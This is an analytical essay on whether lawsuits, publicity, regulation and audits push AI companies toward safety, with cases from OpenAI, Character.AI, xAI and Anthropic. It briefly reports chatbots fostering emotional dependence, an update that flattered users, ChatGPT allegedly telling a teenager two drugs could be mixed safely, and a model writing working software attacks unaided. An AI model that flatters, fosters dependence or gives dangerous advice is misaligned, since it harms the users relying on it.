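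Publicity about dangerous conditions can begin before anyone dies. The mining companies had to report violations even when nobody was hurt. The closest equivalent for AI would be to publish the results of outside tests, including the ones a model failed. Allmendinger and colleagues note one such case, in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

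## What AI firms do beyond what the law requires

In September 2025, five weeks after a family sued OpenAI over their son's death, the company gave parents new controls over their children's ChatGPT accounts. The lawsuit may have caused the change, but OpenAI may also have wanted to reassure parents choosing a chatbot, prevent a new law, or protect children from harm. The timing fits all four explanations, and several could be true at once.

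The motive matters because it determines what would make the company do more. If OpenAI acted from fear of lawsuits, stricter liability should lead to more safety work. If it acted from conviction, stricter liability might add little, and a new chief executive could undo the measure. Outsiders can't observe motives, but each one leaves somewhat different traces:

| Motive | What one would expect to see |
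|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits | The measure answers what plaintiffs allege |
| Hope of sales | It protects paying customers, and the firm advertises it |
| Expected regulation | It resembles a pending bill or arrives just before a legal deadline |
| Conviction | The firm accepts a real cost, even where few outsiders would notice, and keeps the measure when pressure fades |

It therefore helps to know whether the law already required a measure, what happened just before it, what it cost and whether it lasted.

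### After the lawsuits over children

Character.AI responded to litigation in two stages. After the first suit over a teenager's suicide, it announced that it had hired managers to lead its work on safety and content rules, as well as more safety engineers, according to an incident record cited in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). A year later it went much further and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

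No law in force required the ban, but the company cited questions from regulators as one reason for it. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company and six other firms. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to keep minors from using AI companions. The company faced pressure from lawsuits, regulators and legislators at the same time, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed to the decision.

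The ban may have cost less than it seems. The company's chief executive said in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* that it had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were minors. If those teenagers brought in a tenth of revenue, losing them all would have cost about $530,000 in the company's best month. But the company spent about $7 million a month on computing in 2026, so if teenagers would have used a tenth of that, excluding them saved $700,000 a month. Many teenagers probably lied about their age, and they may have chatted more or paid less than adults, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, a firm that spends more on serving its users than they pay can afford to turn some away, though its investors may object if growth slows.

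The ban also left the product largely unchanged. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that it did not address the design features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent.

K-12 Dive reported that Character.AI also promised to launch and fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab. Less than a year later the company was bankrupt. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it warned that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer, so by then any promise of long-term funding was unreliable.

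Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced the controls, along with other changes, after the Raine family sued. Parents can use them to set hours when a child cannot use ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI added age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the times of day when the account is active. If the user appears to be under 18, ChatGPT restricts sexual role play, depictions of self-harm and other sensitive material. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

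OpenAI's age prediction seems to go beyond what the law requires. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, protects users whom a company knows to be minors but does not require the company to find out which users are minors. By estimating ages, OpenAI may even have taken on duties it could have avoided by not checking.

OpenAI's age prediction protects children, but it also had a commercial reason. OpenAI had said it would let adults see some material that it previously blocked for everyone, and it needed age checks to do so, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* points out. The main drawback is that the software can mistake adults for minors. If 10% of 700 million users were minors and the system misjudged 3% of the rest, it would wrongly restrict about 19 million adults until they proved their age.

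In August 2026 OpenAI combined and extended these measures in a version of ChatGPT for teenagers (Axios, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The measures have lasted and grown, but it is less clear that they work. The children's media charity Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers even after the parental controls arrived. Its staff Torney and Radesky add in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't turn them on. They had not yet tested the teen version, and wanted to know how many families had linked their accounts and how quickly warnings reached parents.

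One would expect a company worried about design claims to add these features, because a visible safeguard counts for more in such claims than a long testing programme. But OpenAI has changed its testing too. It told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that since GPT-5.3 it has tested how new models handle mental health before releasing them. And in April 2025, four months before the Raine suit, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, apparently prompted only by complaints about the product.

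### When the victims are not customers

An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months earlier because of conversations about violence. Twelve employees had reportedly seen an imminent risk and recommended telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. The killer opened a second account, which OpenAI missed.

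The Future of Life Institute reports that after the shooting, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible and promised Canadian police a direct contact. Karpoff's rule predicts little pressure from customers here, because the victims were strangers to the company. Customers may even dislike the changes, since users in Zou's survey valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations more than any other privacy feature. Public anger and the Canadian government are more likely to explain OpenAI's response than lost sales.

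xAI's response to the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was weaker. It first blamed users, then blocked such edits on X. Journalists found that people could still make the images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. A company that wanted only to end the bad publicity had less reason to fix the app, where fewer people would see the results.

### Holding back a powerful model

In April 2026 Anthropic developed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to sell to everyone. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance, with some runs costing less than $50.

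American law did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. In Europe, an unrestricted release might have breached the duty to mitigate systemic risks, although the EU could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Until then, the restriction had kept this level of ability off the general market for about two months. For the earlier example of a model earning $5 billion a year at a 50% margin, two months of lost sales would cost about $420 million in profit. The real cost was probably lower, because Anthropic's other models were still on sale, some of the selected organisations may have paid for access, and a firm short of computing power gives up less by limiting a model that is expensive to run.

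Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for the decision to withhold the model from the public, because victims of hacking can rarely trace an attack to a particular model. Commercial motives are more plausible. Software companies pay to use AI models, and they would object if a supplier helped criminals attack their products. Warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises the firm's technology.

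The prospect of government intervention may have been the strongest reason to restrict the April release. When Fable 5 came out in June, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security. An unrestricted release in April could well have brought a similar order sooner. The restriction is still better evidence of conviction than the measures for teenagers, because it probably cost more and mainly protected people who could not have sued.

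A company that holds back once is not committed to doing so again. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

### Letting outside assessors in

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. A month later, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI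 can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

No American law yet required any of this, since Illinois's audits start only in 2028. The direct cost is also trivial. If six assessors each cost $1 million a year and Anthropic paid for all of them, the total would be less than its revenue for one hour.

The legal exposure could be far more expensive, because an assessor's report that a laboratory ignored a danger would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff. A company that cared only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to keep assessors out. Other audiences seem more important here. Anthropic published its prospectus 11 days after its announcement, and investors may value outside checks. OpenAI's announcement came about a month after eight states sued it, partly for allegedly exaggerating the safety of its products. Outside reports could make its claims more believable, though the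 company may have begun negotiating with the assessors before the states sued.

How much the arrangements reveal will depend on how the companies use their powers to redact and delay reports. Redacting a customer's name does little harm, but redacting which test a model failed would remove most of a report's value to customers and insurers. A two-month delay could mean the report appears after the model is released. An assessor that needs the work may also hesitate to criticise, so the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about financial ties and commercial dependence between them and their evaluators.

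### What a public audit changed

An older case gives firmer evidence that outside testing can change a product. *Gender Shades*, an audit published in February 2018, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's sex from photographs. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's fell from about 21% to 1.5%.

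"Actionable Auditing" also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit, "Gender Shades", had not named. Their systems still misclassified the gender of 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. No law had required the firms named in the first audit to improve, and the comparison suggests that they did so because it had named them.

This argument has two gaps. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the same way before, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The named companies may also have tuned their software to the type of photograph in the audit, which showed members of parliament. The remedy was also unusually convenient, because the companies could make a more accurate product to sell by adding more varied photographs to their training data. If an audit found a model too willing to help hackers, the remedy would make the model less useful to some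 customers.

### What usually follows an AI failure

Well-known cases may not be typical. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 incident entries from three public databases, each with one news article, and used a language model to extract what anyone reportedly did afterwards. They found at least one response in 71% of the articles and sorted the responses into 32 types. The table shows the most relevant groups of responses, with the lowest and highest figures across the three databases.

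| Reported response | Share of entries with a classified response |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or limits on selling the product | 13–16% |
| Training, hiring or support for those affected | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

This result is not directly comparable with Le Jeune and colleagues' seemingly less encouraging finding that deployers changed nothing after 69% of chatbot failures, because the two studies count different things. Popchanovska and colleagues count a lawsuit or a regulator's order as a response, whether or not the company changes anything. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service after fixing several violations. Popchanovska and colleagues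 record this as a restriction of the system, although OpenAI was reacting to a legal order.

News reports also give a distorted picture. They miss companies that retrain a model without announcing it and companies that do nothing and escape notice, so the figure for denial and avoidance is probably too low. A single article, often the first about an incident, will also miss a repair made six months later. Popchanovska and colleagues do not check whether companies kept their promises or whether their responses reduced harm. In a separate check, about 87% of the extracted statements were faithful to the articles.

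The data can't show whether lawsuits lead to safety work. Researchers could learn more by following each incident for several years and recording the date of every lawsuit and product change.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ for its plans to control AI systems that might match or exceed human abilities.

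Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's grade had risen and four other companies' grades had fallen, including OpenAI's. Lawsuits against AI companies multiplied over the same months. The lower grades are hardly evidence that litigation fails, because the index had just added a measure of safety incidents that includes the lawsuits. More lawsuits can now lower a company's grade directly, even if they also make it more careful. xAI also stopped answering the institute's questionnaire, which left the experts with less information.

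The grades largely reflect what companies disclose. The institute cannot verify their claims, and a firm that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly. Still, legal pressure alone does not easily explain the gap between OpenAI and xAI, since both operate in the United States and face lawsuits. Their managers appear to have made different choices.

Expected regulation probably explains part of what the better companies publish. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August, and California's law took effect the following January. The institute's reviewers found that some of these frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

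### Why surveys of executives cannot settle the question

In a 2025 survey of 975 senior executives by the consultancy EY, 99% said that AI-related risks had cost their company money, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. The average loss was about $4.4 million, which is less than half a percent of annual revenue because the companies all had revenue above $1 billion. EY also found that companies that monitored their AI in real time and had an oversight committee were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth.

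EY sells advice on AI governance, so it gains if executives conclude that governance is profitable. This may affect which questions it asks and which answers it puts in the press release, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. "AI-related risks" is also a broad category, and the most common risk in the survey was failure to comply with AI regulations. Avoiding losses from that is a reason to comply with the law, not to go beyond it.

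The link with revenue growth would prove little even if a university had found it. Suppose that monitoring has no effect on growth and that half of all companies are well run. Of the well-run companies, 80% monitor their AI and 60% grow. Of the others, 20% monitor and 30% grow. Then 54% of the companies that monitor grow, compared with 36% of those that don't. Monitoring appears to make growth 50% more likely, although good management explains the whole difference. Growing companies may also have more money to spend on committees.

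### An experiment with managers

Random assignment removes this problem because good managers should be about equally common in each group. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) reports an August 2019 experiment that randomly assigned 1,245 American managers in health care, transport and retail to read one of several short texts about AI. One group of 254 read that existing law, including tort and civil rights law, already applied to their companies' use of AI. A control group of 241 read a text that did not mention the law.

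Managers who read about existing law gave more weight to safety and accidents than the control group did. If 50% of the control group had given safety the top rating, about 60% of these managers would have done so. They also planned to use AI in about 14–16% fewer business processes. But their planned AI budgets did not change significantly, and they did not plan to spend a significantly larger share on training staff to use AI. The threat of liability seems to have reduced their planned use of AI more clearly than it increased their willingness to pay for safer AI.

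Even the effect on attitudes may not come from liability. Managers who read about California's privacy law, which has little to do with accidents, also gave safety more weight. Any mention of regulation may have prompted them to give responsible-sounding answers. The experiment, which took place three years before ChatGPT's release, recorded what managers said after a few minutes' reading. Most of them would have been deciding whether to use AI, not how long to test a new model.

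### Cheaper ways to reduce the bill

A firm that fears liability can reduce either the risk of harm or the share of the harm it has to pay for. In the running example, a company that pays for half the harm it does spends $2.47 million a year on extra safety and has a total expected cost of $6.94 million. If a new law cut its share to a quarter, it would reduce its safety spending to $1.16 million and its total expected cost would fall to $4.32 million. The company would therefore pay up to $2.62 million a year for such a law, more than it now spends on safety. Ten similar companies could split the cost of lobbying, and each would get the full benefit.

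AI companies have lobbied on liability for years. In 2023 OpenAI pressed the EU to limit liability for general-purpose models, according to an earlier Future of Life Institute review. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic also criticised the bill, but after winning changes that softened it, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

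Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's Greg Brockman co-founded with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. That would pay for ten of the two-week, $12 million tests in the earlier example. According to the institute's 2026 index, the group opposes "burdensome regulation", including liability requirements and safety tests before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not directly fund such groups.

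Some AI companies support safety laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. Supporting a rule is not necessarily a sacrifice, since a company that already does what the rule requires gains when its rivals have to do the same.

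Companies' lobbying against liability supports the claim that liability matters to them, since they would be unlikely to pay to avoid lawsuits that they expected to cost them nothing. It also shows that this concern need not lead to safer products.

Contracts and disclaimers are even cheaper. A clause that halves a company's share of the harm has the same effect on its incentives as the law in the example, and a lawyer can write it in a few hours, but it binds only the people who accept it. Companies often combine the two approaches. When a Texas couple alleged that ChatGPT had told their son he could safely mix two drugs, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. It added that it had since replaced that version and developed new safeguards with clinicians.

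### What a causal test would need

To find out whether liability makes AI firms safer, researchers would need a natural experiment like the caps on malpractice damages, with safety measured before and after the law changed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December, could provide one. Large laboratories sell much the same model everywhere, so the directive could make their American products safer too, which would hide its effect in a comparison with America. A study of small firms that sell in only one country would be more informative. It could test their medical chatbots before and after the directive takes effect, in countries that adopt it on time and in countries that adopt it late.

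Publicity would be easier to study because researchers could control it. They could test 100 companies' customer-service chatbots, publish the results for 50 chosen at random, and retest all 100 six months later with new questions. If changes in error rates had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the difference between the two groups' average changes would have a standard error of one point. If the chatbots with published results improved by at least two points more on average than the others, the difference would be hard to dismiss as chance.

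No such test on AI firms is widely known. Lee and colleagues changed what managers read but not what their companies stood to lose. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier scores for their comparison firms.

There are too few leading laboratories for a statistical study of them alone to show much, so internal documents may be the best evidence available. If the Raine case or one like it goes to trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed parental controls, including any that mention the lawsuit.
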